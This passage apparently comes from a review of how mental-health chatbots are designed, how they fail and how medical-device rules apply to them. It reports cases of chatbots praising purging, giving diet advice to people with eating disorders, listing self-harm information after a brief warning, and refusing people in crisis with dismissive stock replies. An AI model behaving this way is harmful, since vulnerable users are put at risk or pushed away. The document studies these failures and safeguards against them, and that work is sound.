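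Du and colleagues recommend hybrid systems, but their analysis had no hybrid category, and the figure they cite in support is a chatbot's accuracy in an earlier study. The paper's affiliations include a company, Beijing Yuxin Technology, alongside Beijing Forestry University. The company affiliation is relevant to the paper's advice on which products suit which services, though the pooled figures do not obviously favour either type.

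A newer meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026), found the same general pattern. Chatbots that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies and had almost no effect on anxiety across eight.

### Trials that compare designs directly

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few randomised comparisons of rules and generated text, run by the company behind Woebot. The study assigned 160 adults to one of two versions of the same app for two weeks in October and November 2023. One version was rule-based, and the other used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a 2022 model, for most of its features. The task, population and most of the product were therefore the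 same in both groups.

Users were about equally satisfied with both versions and reported equally strong bonds with them. The clearest difference was in how accurately the app restated users' problems. Users confirmed that the generative version had it right in 286 of 292 cases (98%), compared with 178 of 258 (69%) for the rule-based version. The trial was too small to test for differences between the groups, it did not measure symptoms, and all its authors worked for the company.

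The generative version was also a hybrid rather than an end-to-end model. A classifier checked every message for signs of intended harm and kept flagged messages from reaching the language model. Another classifier caught off-topic messages, and a program checked each generated reply for banned words and correct format. The trial therefore compared scripts with a language model that had extensive safeguards, and its results do not show how a model without them would behave.

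In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) gave 227 people a live session with either a language model alone, the same model plus a "clinical reasoning layer" made by the company Limbic, or a licensed therapist. Clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Models with the layer scored 43% higher on a standard scale of therapeutic competence than those without it, and the gain was similar for GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. This is good evidence that adding something around a model can improve its sessions. But the layer is proprietary and is not simply a set of explicit rules, so we cannot tell from the study what such rules would contribute. Limbic also reports a 52% recovery rate among the app users with most exposure to the layer, against 33% among those with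 less. That exposure was not random, and people who complete more structured sessions may differ in other ways.

Structure can also come from a prompt or a workflow. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) tested a language-model workflow for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The workflow kept to the method about as well as a novice human coach and somewhat better than a rule-based agent, but the study was a small proof of concept.

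### A script rewritten as a prompt

*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model follows a treatment script. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping people plan activities that lift their mood. With clinicians' help, the team rewrote the script of Cady, a rule-based chatbot, as a long prompt for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The resulting system is end-to-end because no program outside the model controls the session's seven phases.

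GPT-4o also played the 48 users, based on case descriptions from psychotherapy training, so no patients took part. Ten clinicians, eight of them still in training, rated the sessions on a 14-item scale designed for human therapists. The average was 4.03 out of 6, and 13 items scored above 3, the threshold for satisfactory delivery. Item scores ranged from 2.92 for explaining why rewards help to 5.42 for assessing mood.

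The chatbot was weakest where the script called for judgement. For example, it accepted an evening nap as a planned activity without checking whether that was a good idea for someone with depression. In two sessions, it answered each of the simulated user's questions and did not return to the treatment. One user kept asking general self-help questions, and the other kept replying, "What if that doesn't help?"

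Even so, Kuhlmeier and colleagues report that all 48 sessions completed all seven phases. They measured completion by markers that the model wrote as it moved between phases, so a session could count as complete even if the treatment had turned into questions and answers. A state machine would at least track the phase outside the model, although a language model might still determine when a phase is finished, as in *Structure Matters*.

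The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the prompt works better than Cady's original script. The clinicians also found the simulated users too easy, rating their difficulty at 1.23 out of 6. The simulated users readily suggested several activities they enjoyed, whereas real patients with depression often can't think of any.

### Benefit with staff behind the chatbot

Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, has stronger evidence of benefit. In its trial, 106 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder used it, while 104 others waited for access. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms and 31% in anxiety symptoms.

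Those percentages describe only the people who used Therabot, and the waiting group improved too. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives both groups' results on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, scores had fallen by 7.93 points among users and 4.22 points in the waiting group. The 3.7-point difference is the better estimate of what Therabot added. The effect is worthwhile, but participants knew whether they were getting treatment, and knowing this can itself improve how people rate their symptoms.

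Comparing a chatbot only with a waiting list also can't show which of its features helps. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026) compared a structured therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention over three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depressive symptoms relative to no intervention, so either would have looked effective in a trial like Therabot's.

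Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, staff corrected replies 13 times, for instance when Therabot had given medical advice, and intervened another 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Checking replies after they are sent cannot prevent a patient from reading bad advice, but it can limit how long the patient believes it.

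About 100 participants sent Therabot an average of 260 messages each, roughly 26,000 in total, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 messages a day would need about 50 corrections a day, and its staff would have to read every reply to find the ones that needed correcting. The trial measured Therabot's benefit with staff correcting its replies. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said at the time that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

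### Why trials of benefit say little about safety

A trial with about a hundred people can estimate a chatbot's average benefit fairly well, but it can easily miss serious harm, which is rare. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 500, a trial with 106 users would have about an 81% chance of including no cases.

Many trials also leave out the people at greatest risk. Du and colleagues excluded people at risk of suicide from their analysis. The Woebot trial excluded anyone with suicidal plans or intent, or an attempt in the past year. The results of these studies cannot show how a chatbot treats a patient in crisis, and deployed chatbots have failed such patients.

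Reviewing the replies themselves gives more direct evidence. Campellone and colleagues checked all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules against medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answering off-topic questions. If the replies were independent, the true rate of violations could still be as high as one in 740. The rules also did not cover everything, and one reply that the reviewers marked as undesirable passed every check. When a user wrote only that they felt hungover, the app replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

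Safety ratings depend on which dangers come up during testing. Clinicians gave the behavioural-activation chatbot 5.90 out of 6 for safe messages, its best rating on any therapeutic skill. Some simulated users were described as having suicidal thoughts, but none mentioned them, so the crisis protocol never ran. To test it, Kuhlmeier and colleagues propose scripted users who move from vague hopelessness to explicit statements about suicide, with the correct response fixed in advance.

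Alert figures have a similar limitation, since they leave out crises that trigger no alert. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), 8% of participants triggered a safety alert, staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and nobody needed further contact. Staff evidently coped with these alerts.

### Which results a newer model could overturn

Many studies do not identify the version of the model they tested. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies in which 99.3% evaluated closed models without giving enough detail to determine the version. Tayal and colleagues also name only "GPT-4". Among the studies here, the newest model with a known date is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old.

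| Study | Model | Result most likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Tayal and colleagues | T5-based interpreter (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) | The hybrid's lead in accuracy, and its trouble with quantities |
| Campellone and colleagues | text-davinci-003 (2022) | Equal satisfaction with both versions |
| Dartmouth | Therabot's own fine-tuned model (trial published in 2025) | The rate of corrections |
| Kuhlmeier and colleagues | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Weak follow-up questions and lost sessions |
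| Rollwage and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3 (2024), and Claude and Gemini (versions not given) | The size of the gain from the added layer |

Newer models follow instructions better, so a current one would probably stay within 40 words more often and avoid mentioning the database. It might also look up salt values more accurately than the hybrid did. Better models could also raise the pooled effects for language-model chatbots, while a rule-based chatbot stays the same until someone rewrites it.

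Other results follow from the architecture. A program that counts words can reject every reply that is too long, whereas a prompt cannot guarantee that a model will write short ones. The 100 g default will keep producing wrong answers whenever the weight is missing until somebody changes the rule, however good the interpreter becomes. How easily errors can be traced also depends on the architecture. Tayal and colleagues could sort the hybrid's errors by cause, including 27 missed values, nine misidentified foods and five mistakes in arithmetic. With GPT-4, they could see that an answer was wrong but not which entry or calculation had produced it. A more accurate model would make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones would be no easier to trace.

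Developers could get both advantages by letting a strong model interpret "forkfuls" and requiring it to pass the food and weight to a lookup program that stores them. Nobody has yet tested such a hybrid system with these patients. In *Thesis Proposal*, Tayal and Di Eugenio (2025) plan a similar system, in which graphs control the course of the conversation and a language model words the replies, followed by a user study. A fair test would have the same patients use one current model with and without the lookup program, and score both versions against a dietitian's answers.

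## Failures seen in use and in tests

Trials seldom catch rare, serious failures, so most known cases come from journalists, users, transcript reviews and tests designed to provoke a bad reply. Developers can't use these cases to estimate how often a system will fail, but they can learn what causes failures. They can also recognise most of these causes in the logs if they record the right fields.

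### Messages that no rule anticipated

In December 2018, the BBC reporter Geoff White tested two scripted therapy apps, Woebot and Wysa, by posing as a child in trouble. *2.3.1 Safety* reports that when a supposed 12-year-old told Woebot they were being forced to have sex, it replied that it was sorry, but that this showed how much they cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful". When the tester added that they were scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to make it more balanced. Neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help, and both missed signs of eating disorders and drug use. At the time, a London health trust was recommending Wysa for children after testing it with staff and young people. Both companies promised or made changes to their software.

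Rewriting a negative thought is a standard exercise for worries that exaggerate a danger, but here the danger was real. The app had apparently matched the disclosure to a reply meant for ordinary distress. The logs of such a failure show a routine scripted reply and no triggered safety rule. An auditor can find similar failures by listing all the messages that triggered each scripted reply.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar review of Tessa, a scripted chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. The team collected 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Tessa often asked an open question and then praised the answer, whatever it was. When asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back. The team changed the reply to thank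 users for thinking about the question, which removed the praise but still did not address the problem.

The review took little staff time, at most 60 hours over six months, but that is about 1.4 seconds per line of transcript, so reviewers could easily have overlooked something. Fixes also caused new faults. After the team added a reminder for people who had not entered a study number, users who wrote "STOP" kept getting messages. Rerunning stored conversations after every change can catch such faults before they reach patients.

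### Crisis replies that vary

An end-to-end model replies to every message, including ones nobody anticipated, but the reply may be harmful. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give harmful replies. They drew 2,046 messages from 12 public mental-health datasets and used GPT-4o mini to sort them into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis", dropping two because the model's labels for them varied. Five models then answered each remaining message three times, producing 30,660 replies. GPT-4o mini scored each reply three times from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience.

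| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 1.2% at most |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The first column looks reassuring mainly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. The second column is more useful to a builder, though the figures are approximate. GPT-4o mini's scores were within one point of the experts' ratings 84% of the time, while the two experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time, and a one-point difference can decide whether a reply counts as harmful. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models tested, but its own replies received the lowest average score, so its scoring was not obviously biased towards them. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small or fast versions,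 so current flagship models may do better.

The models handled explicit statements of distress fairly well. They did worse when a user asked for information without explaining why. One message asked whether it was possible to hurt oneself without feeling pain. GPT-4o mini labelled this message as self-harm when asked to check for danger, but as a chatbot it answered yes and listed explanations. A hybrid system can prevent this by running the detector first and using a rule to choose the reply.

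Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast often began harmful replies with a brief warning and then gave detailed instructions. A log check that only looks for a phrase such as "contact a professional" would pass these replies.

Newer models still make such errors. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 90 questions from older adults and their carers to GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Seed2.0 Pro. Psychiatrists rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty of the questions called for immediate emergency or crisis assessment. GPT-5.5 Instant recommended too little urgency for 5 of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 8 and Seed2.0 Pro for 11.

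The researchers also asked 30 of the questions again in new conversations. The clinical advice stayed consistent for 27, 25 and 22 of them. An auditor can't find this inconsistency in a transcript, because each user sees only one answer. The auditor has to replay the same message several times and compare the urgency of the replies. The remedy is a rule that sets the level of urgency once the system has the relevant facts.

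### Missing and foreign helplines

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests outside the United States, yet the models commonly gave American contact details. Models can also give numbers that are out of date or invented. A user in crisis who dials a number that doesn't work may not try another.

A program finds this fault by comparing the number in the reply with the user's country, so the log needs a field for country. Rules can contain the same mistake. The crisis check that Lyu and colleagues wrote accepts only 988 and 911, so in Britain it would block a reply that correctly gave the Samaritans' number. A safer design keeps a list of helplines by country, with opening hours and the date when somebody last checked them, and has a program insert the right number.

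### Agreement with harmful beliefs

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates technology for families, tested five therapy apps for *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026). According to its advice to parents, its researchers found that Wysa, which has more than six million users, celebrated purging and rapid weight loss. Wysa is a hybrid system, so rules around a model prevent this failure only if one of them covers it.

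When a system agrees with a user's risky behaviour or delusion, the failure is hard to find in logs because the user seems content and no alarm goes off. It appears as praise or agreement right after the user mentions the behaviour or belief. A rule can check for this when clinicians have named the behaviour, as the non-reinforcement check does for self-harm and disordered eating. Delusions take too many forms to list, so clinicians have to read some of the long conversations that raised no alarm. An earlier assessment of general chatbots by Common Sense Media (2025) found that their replies about suicide had improved a lot, but that they still missed warning signs of other conditions, including mania and psychosis.

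Alleged failures of this kind have also led to lawsuits. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

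### Decline over long conversations

CSBA's *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren’t good for addressing teens’ mental health* reports that, in the same tests of general chatbots, the models gave suitable replies in short exchanges, but "performance degraded dramatically" in longer, more realistic conversations. Length may be only part of the cause, because Peart and colleagues kept it constant and most models still did far worse when the warning signs were scattered. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues joined each user's messages into one, so their results don't help answer this question.

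Each reply in a long conversation can look fine even when the whole is unsafe. Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026), in *All Required, In Order*, propose checking the log by phase instead of by reply. A phase is a task that the conversation must complete, such as identifying the drug. For each phase j, the evaluator records the turn sⱼ at which it starts, the turn eⱼ at which it finishes, and a verdict vⱼ, which is 1 if the phase was completed properly. The conversation passes if

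vⱼ = 1 for every required phase j, and eᵢ < sⱼ whenever phase i must come before phase j.

Suppose a chatbot advises the patient with the four tablets about the next dose at turn 4 and learns at turn 6 that the drug is amlodipine. Both phases are complete and the advice may be right, but the conversation fails the check because the chatbot gave it before it could know whether the advice was safe. The check also detects when a chatbot never asks about self-harm. Mistakes about where a phase starts or ends would affect the check too. Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrate the method on two case studies but do not measure its error rate on a large set of conversations.

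### A risk label that hid a disclosure

Hybrid systems can fail when one part passes its result to another. The chatbot Alongside, which schools provide to students, has a dashboard for counsellors. In the tests for *AI Mental Health Apps*, Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". A counsellor relying on the dashboard might never have opened the conversation.

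The log stores the disclosure beside the wrong label, but nobody will notice the error unless someone reads a sample of the messages marked as safe. Human follow-up worked well when the label was right. In simulated crises on Alongside and another school app, Sonar, a person contacted the test account's guardian and the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

### How Tessa came to give diet advice

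The best-known failure of a health chatbot involved Tessa and began with a change that its owners say they didn't know about. The original version led users through eight written conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and healthy eating. Its creators intended it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder, and their study excluded those who already had one. X2AI, later called Cass, ran the software and supplied a crisis module and a classifier that labeled users' answers as positive or negative.

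*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that the chatbot Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used a classifier, and Chan and colleagues themselves call Tessa a hybrid. But the classifier could only choose among replies that people had written. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said that by design the chatbot "couldn't go off the rails".

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had funded the work, put Tessa on its website in February 2022, alongside a helpline staffed by people. That year, Cass added what it called an enhanced question-and-answer feature. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that this feature used generative AI, so Tessa could compose answers nobody had written or approved.

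The first known complaint came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa's advice to choose "healthy" snacks, such as fruit, over "unhealthy" ones, such as crisps. The wording was quickly removed. On 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that the helpline would close and that it would expand its use of Tessa. According to KFF Health News, one volunteer then asked Tessa some common questions and got unrelated links.

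In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The chatbot suggested ideas including "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such weight-loss advice can worsen an eating disorder. Maxwell published an account of her experience, and NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after she sent the organisation screenshots.

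Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, but Liz Thompson, the head of NEDA, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that it would not have agreed. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer earlier in 2023 and that Cass had dealt with it, but Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. Rauws attributed the snack advice to the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

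Thompson suggested that bad actors had been trying to trick the chatbot during a surge in traffic, but Maxwell received "off messaging" replies without trying to trick it. VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* reports that Thompson put such replies at 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25.

A log that recorded the source of each reply, either the script's identifier and author or the model's version, could have settled most of these disputes. In a system that should send only approved text, a program can also compare each logged reply with the approved scripts, allowing for inserted names, and raise an alert when none matches. Such an alert would have revealed the change the first time Tessa sent a generated answer, months before Maxwell's conversation.

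### Middleware to prevent another Tessa

Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose a layer of software between the user and the chatbot. It works in four steps:

1. A program searches the user's message for forbidden patterns, such as "lose weight", "deficit", "restrict" or a number followed by "calories".
2. If the message passes, a language model writes an answer, followed by a verdict on whether the exchange is safe and which rules it breaks. Doing both in one call saves time and money.
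3. The program discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable, which makes the design fail-closed.
4. A final search looks for forbidden words and numbers in the answer, even when the verdict is "safe". Signs of a crisis should bring in a person.

Researchers tested several safeguards separately on a chatbot that used the small model Gemma 2, with 50 harmful and 50 safe prompts written by GPT-4o mini.

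| Safeguard | Harmful prompts blocked, of 50 | Tokens, relative to no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.0 |
| Strict instructions to the model | 11 | 1.4 |
| Search for forbidden patterns | 26 | 1.0 |
| Judge before the answer | 47 or 50 | 2.1 |
| Judge after the answer | 50 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in one call | 50 | 1.5 |

The paper gives both figures for the judge before the answer, one in the text and the other in a table. Even with perfect scores on 50 prompts, the true miss rate could still be about 6%. Reddy and Reddy counted how many safe prompts each safeguard blocked but don't report the result, which matters because a program that blocked everything would also score 50 out of 50. The prototype had no crisis detection, no handover to a person and no memory of earlier messages, and they did not test the four steps together.

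Tessa's replies provide a rough test of the pattern search. The advice to Maxwell contained "deficit" and a number of calories, so the final search would have caught it. The snack advice contained none of the example patterns, so whether it was blocked would have depended on the model's verdict. The first step would block a user's message such as "I restrict when I'm stressed", even though it describes a symptom.

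Reddy and Reddy describe Tessa as purely scripted, which conflicts with Cass's account. The difference affects the remedy, because their filter deals with bad answers one at a time, but the basic fault was that a supplier could change how Tessa produced its answers without the charity's approval. They do list weak control of changes and the lack of a quick way to return to an earlier version among the causes. A health service could require in its contract that its clinical lead approve each new version before it goes live.

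### Refusing too often

A refusal can do harm, even if a log that counts only harmful replies doesn't flag it. GPT-4o mini often answered people in crisis by saying it was sorry they felt that way but couldn't provide the help they needed, then told them to see a professional. Largely because of these stock replies, 27% of its responses to suicidal messages scored in the middle of the scale. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that such replies may make people feel dismissed and discourage them from seeking help again.

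False alarms can also make people stop using a chatbot. In one session with the original Tessa, a user wrote that negative talk about bodies was "only hurting myself". This triggered the crisis module, which asked about thoughts of suicide. The user said no, but the module kept looping for ten more lines until the user wrote "I broke the bot", left and never returned. Chan and colleagues kept the module on because it might catch a real crisis. A false alarm is worse for the user when the response is stricter. Clare R, a chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, blocks further use of the app when it detects a safety concern.

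Sending everyone to emergency care isn't a safe default. Xiao and colleagues point out that it can increase distress and use up services without making the advice more useful. Explicit rules alone don't prevent excessive caution, since the rule layer that Lyu and colleagues tested blocked 22 of 50 harmless replies. The problem shows up in logs when a user rephrases, protests or leaves after a refusal or crisis prompt. Developers should therefore report the share of safe messages blocked alongside the share of dangerous ones caught.

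### Safeguards that few people test

Olisaeloka and colleagues examined the safeguards used in 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots. The most common was fine-tuning (further training on selected material), used in 12 studies, followed by written instructions to the model in nine. Both make bad replies less likely but cannot rule them out. Only about five systems placed the model inside a larger design with filters, risk classifiers or rules.

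Few teams formally tested their safeguards before people used them, and most did not report how accurate their crisis detectors were. Only two studies had a formal process for recording harmful events, and none defined what counted as one. Most studies had nobody monitoring the conversations. Five excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so their crisis safeguards went largely untested on those most likely to need them. The chatbot HopeBot relied mainly on instructions and answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

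The reviewers conclude that systems with several layers of protection performed better than simpler ones. This is plausible, but the studies had different tasks and users, and they did so little monitoring that a system could appear safe because nobody checked for harm. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 20 studies. Three of them briefly mentioned possible harms, and none systematically tested safety in high-risk situations. Both reviews cover work published up to mid-2025.

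### Causes, signs and remedies

| Cause | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No rule fits the message | A routine scripted reply to a serious disclosure, with no safety rule firing | Group messages by the reply they triggered and read them; add rules and rerun stored conversations |
| The user asks for dangerous information without giving a reason | A factual answer about self-harm or overdose, sometimes after a short warning | Run a detector first and let a rule choose the reply |
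| The model's advice varies by chance | Different levels of urgency when an auditor replays the same message | Fix the urgency by rule once the facts are known |
| The model gives no helpline or a foreign one | No number, or one that doesn't match the user's country | Insert the number from a dated list for each country |
| The model agrees with a harmful belief or behaviour | Praise or assent after a risky statement, with no alarm | Check replies for affirmation; have clinicians read long conversations that raised no alarm |
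| The system loses track in a long conversation | A required step that is missing or out of order | Store facts between turns; check phases and their order |
| The detector assigns the wrong risk label | A disclosure stored beside "none" | Read a regular sample of messages marked as safe |
| The supplier changes the system without approval | A reply that matches no approved script, or a version that nobody signed off | Require approval for each version; alert on unmatched replies; keep the old version ready |
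| The safeguards are too broad | Refusals or crisis prompts after which users protest or leave | Measure blocked safe messages; show crisis resources without ending the conversation |

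## Meeting medical-device rules

Whether medical-device law applies to a health chatbot depends on what its maker intends it to do, regardless of whether the replies come from rules, a language model or both. The maker has to establish whether the product is a device and what its risk class is, then gather evidence, plan for changes and keep records. Explicit rules make little difference to the first two steps but can save a lot of work in the others.

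### Is the product a device?

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, doesn't usually regulate software for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. A program that tells the patient with the four tablets whether to take tonight's dose would probably count as a device, because it is meant to guide treatment. It probably wouldn't count if it only explained what blood pressure is.

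US law also excludes some software for health professionals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two of the considerations, which are whether the software supports the professional's judgement without replacing it and whether the professional can review the basis for its recommendation. A rule record could help with the second, because a clinician can read the facts and the rule behind each recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover a chatbot that advises patients directly.

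The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the intended purpose, which can include monitoring or predicting disease as well as treating it. Great Britain applies a similar test. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guidance in February 2025 on when a digital mental-health product counts as a device.

### Which risk class does it belong to?

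| | Classes, from lowest risk | What mainly decides a chatbot's class | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | I, II, III | The type of device and its intended use | The FDA, for most Class II and III devices |
| European Union | I, IIa, IIb, III | The harm that a wrong decision could cause | An independent notified body, from class IIa upwards |
| Great Britain | I, IIa, IIb, III | Older European rules, which put much advice software in class I | The maker in class I, an approved body above it |

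Most Class II devices reach the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which creates a classification for it. Class III devices generally need premarket approval.

In the EU, Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Wrong advice about an extra dose of amlodipine could plausibly do serious harm, so a builder should expect at least class IIb. Replacing the language model with a script would not lower the class, because the harm from wrong advice would be the same. The MHRA also plans to move riskier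 software into higher classes.

The FDA is considering a more detailed way to describe the risk of generative products. In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, it rates each function on how independently the function acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence, from lowest to highest, are giving information, directing the user, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone.

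*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device submissions, reports the FDA's examples of low-risk and high-risk advice. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high risk, even though the software only provides information.

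On this scale, telling the dizzy patient to skip tonight's tablet would direct an action with potentially severe consequences. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the advice less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chatbot can start with general information about amlodipine and end by telling the patient what to take. The agency regards both missing an emergency and sending everyone to hospital as harms. The same function may be riskier for patients than for doctors, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

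The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. It describes itself as a request for early feedback, not draft or final guidance, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't explain how the two axes relate to Classes I to III. Formal guidance could take years, as it did after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices.

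### The evidence for an insulin app

The FDA's clearance of UpDoc shows what evidence has been enough for a product that combines conversation with explicit rules. UpDoc is a prescription app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the glucose targets, the starting and maximum doses, and how to adjust them. The patient reports by keypad, chat or voice their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the software computes the next dose from the clinician's settings.

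The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists UpDoc as a Class II device, substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests but did no clinical testing, according to the clearance documents (FDA, 2025). If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It also limits each dose change to 20% unless the clinician sets another limit.

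In June 2026, UpDoc announced that it had received the first clearance for medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The FDA's documents describe chat and voice input but don't mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers, partly from the company's patents, that a language model extracts facts and passes them to fixed dosing rules. If so, the main risk is that the model extracts the wrong facts, but the published documents give no error rate for extraction.

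### Testing a generative device like a trainee doctor

The FDA doubts that it can test generative devices in the usual way, because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is therefore considering a competency assessment modelled loosely on how doctors qualify.

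The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the device through well-defined, reusable tests. Three groups of tests would apply to generative devices generally:

- Safety, which includes recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use and admitting uncertainty.
- Clinical proficiency, which includes asking the right questions and calculating doses.
- Generalisability, which includes giving reliable answers when the test repeats or rewords a question, and performing well for different groups of patients.

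Devices that carry out tasks as agents would face further tests. A language-model judge could mark the answers if it met the same standard of independence as a human expert. The judge itself should be tested first, because the one Lyu and colleagues used rejected 55 replies for lacking a crisis number that they contained.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks the device under more realistic conditions. The least demanding method uses stored messages from real patients. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside normal care but its output doesn't affect treatment. Other options are conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study, which not every device would need.

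The FDA would assess the finished product, including its prompts, filters and interface, so good benchmark results for the underlying language model would be unlikely to suffice, as Wilson Sonsini explains. Sound rules would not exempt a hybrid system's language model from this assessment, but the builder could use the rules' test results as part of the evidence.

### Which parts can a team test completely?

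A team can test every case only if there are few enough to run. Suppose a dosing rule uses one glucose reading from 20 to 600, a current dose from 1 to 100 units and ten yes-or-no symptoms. This gives 581 × 100 × 1,024 combinations, or about 59 million, which a computer can run through. If the rule instead averages seven readings, the readings alone can combine in about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways. The team then has to prove properties of the rule with a solver, as Lyu and colleagues did, or test selected values.

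| Part of the hybrid system | How to test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that use a few yes-or-no facts or short lists | Run every combination | Whether the rules are clinically right |
| Rules that use many quantities | Prove stated properties; test values around each limit | Whether the team stated the right properties |
| Fixed replies | Read every one, in every language | Whether patients understand them |
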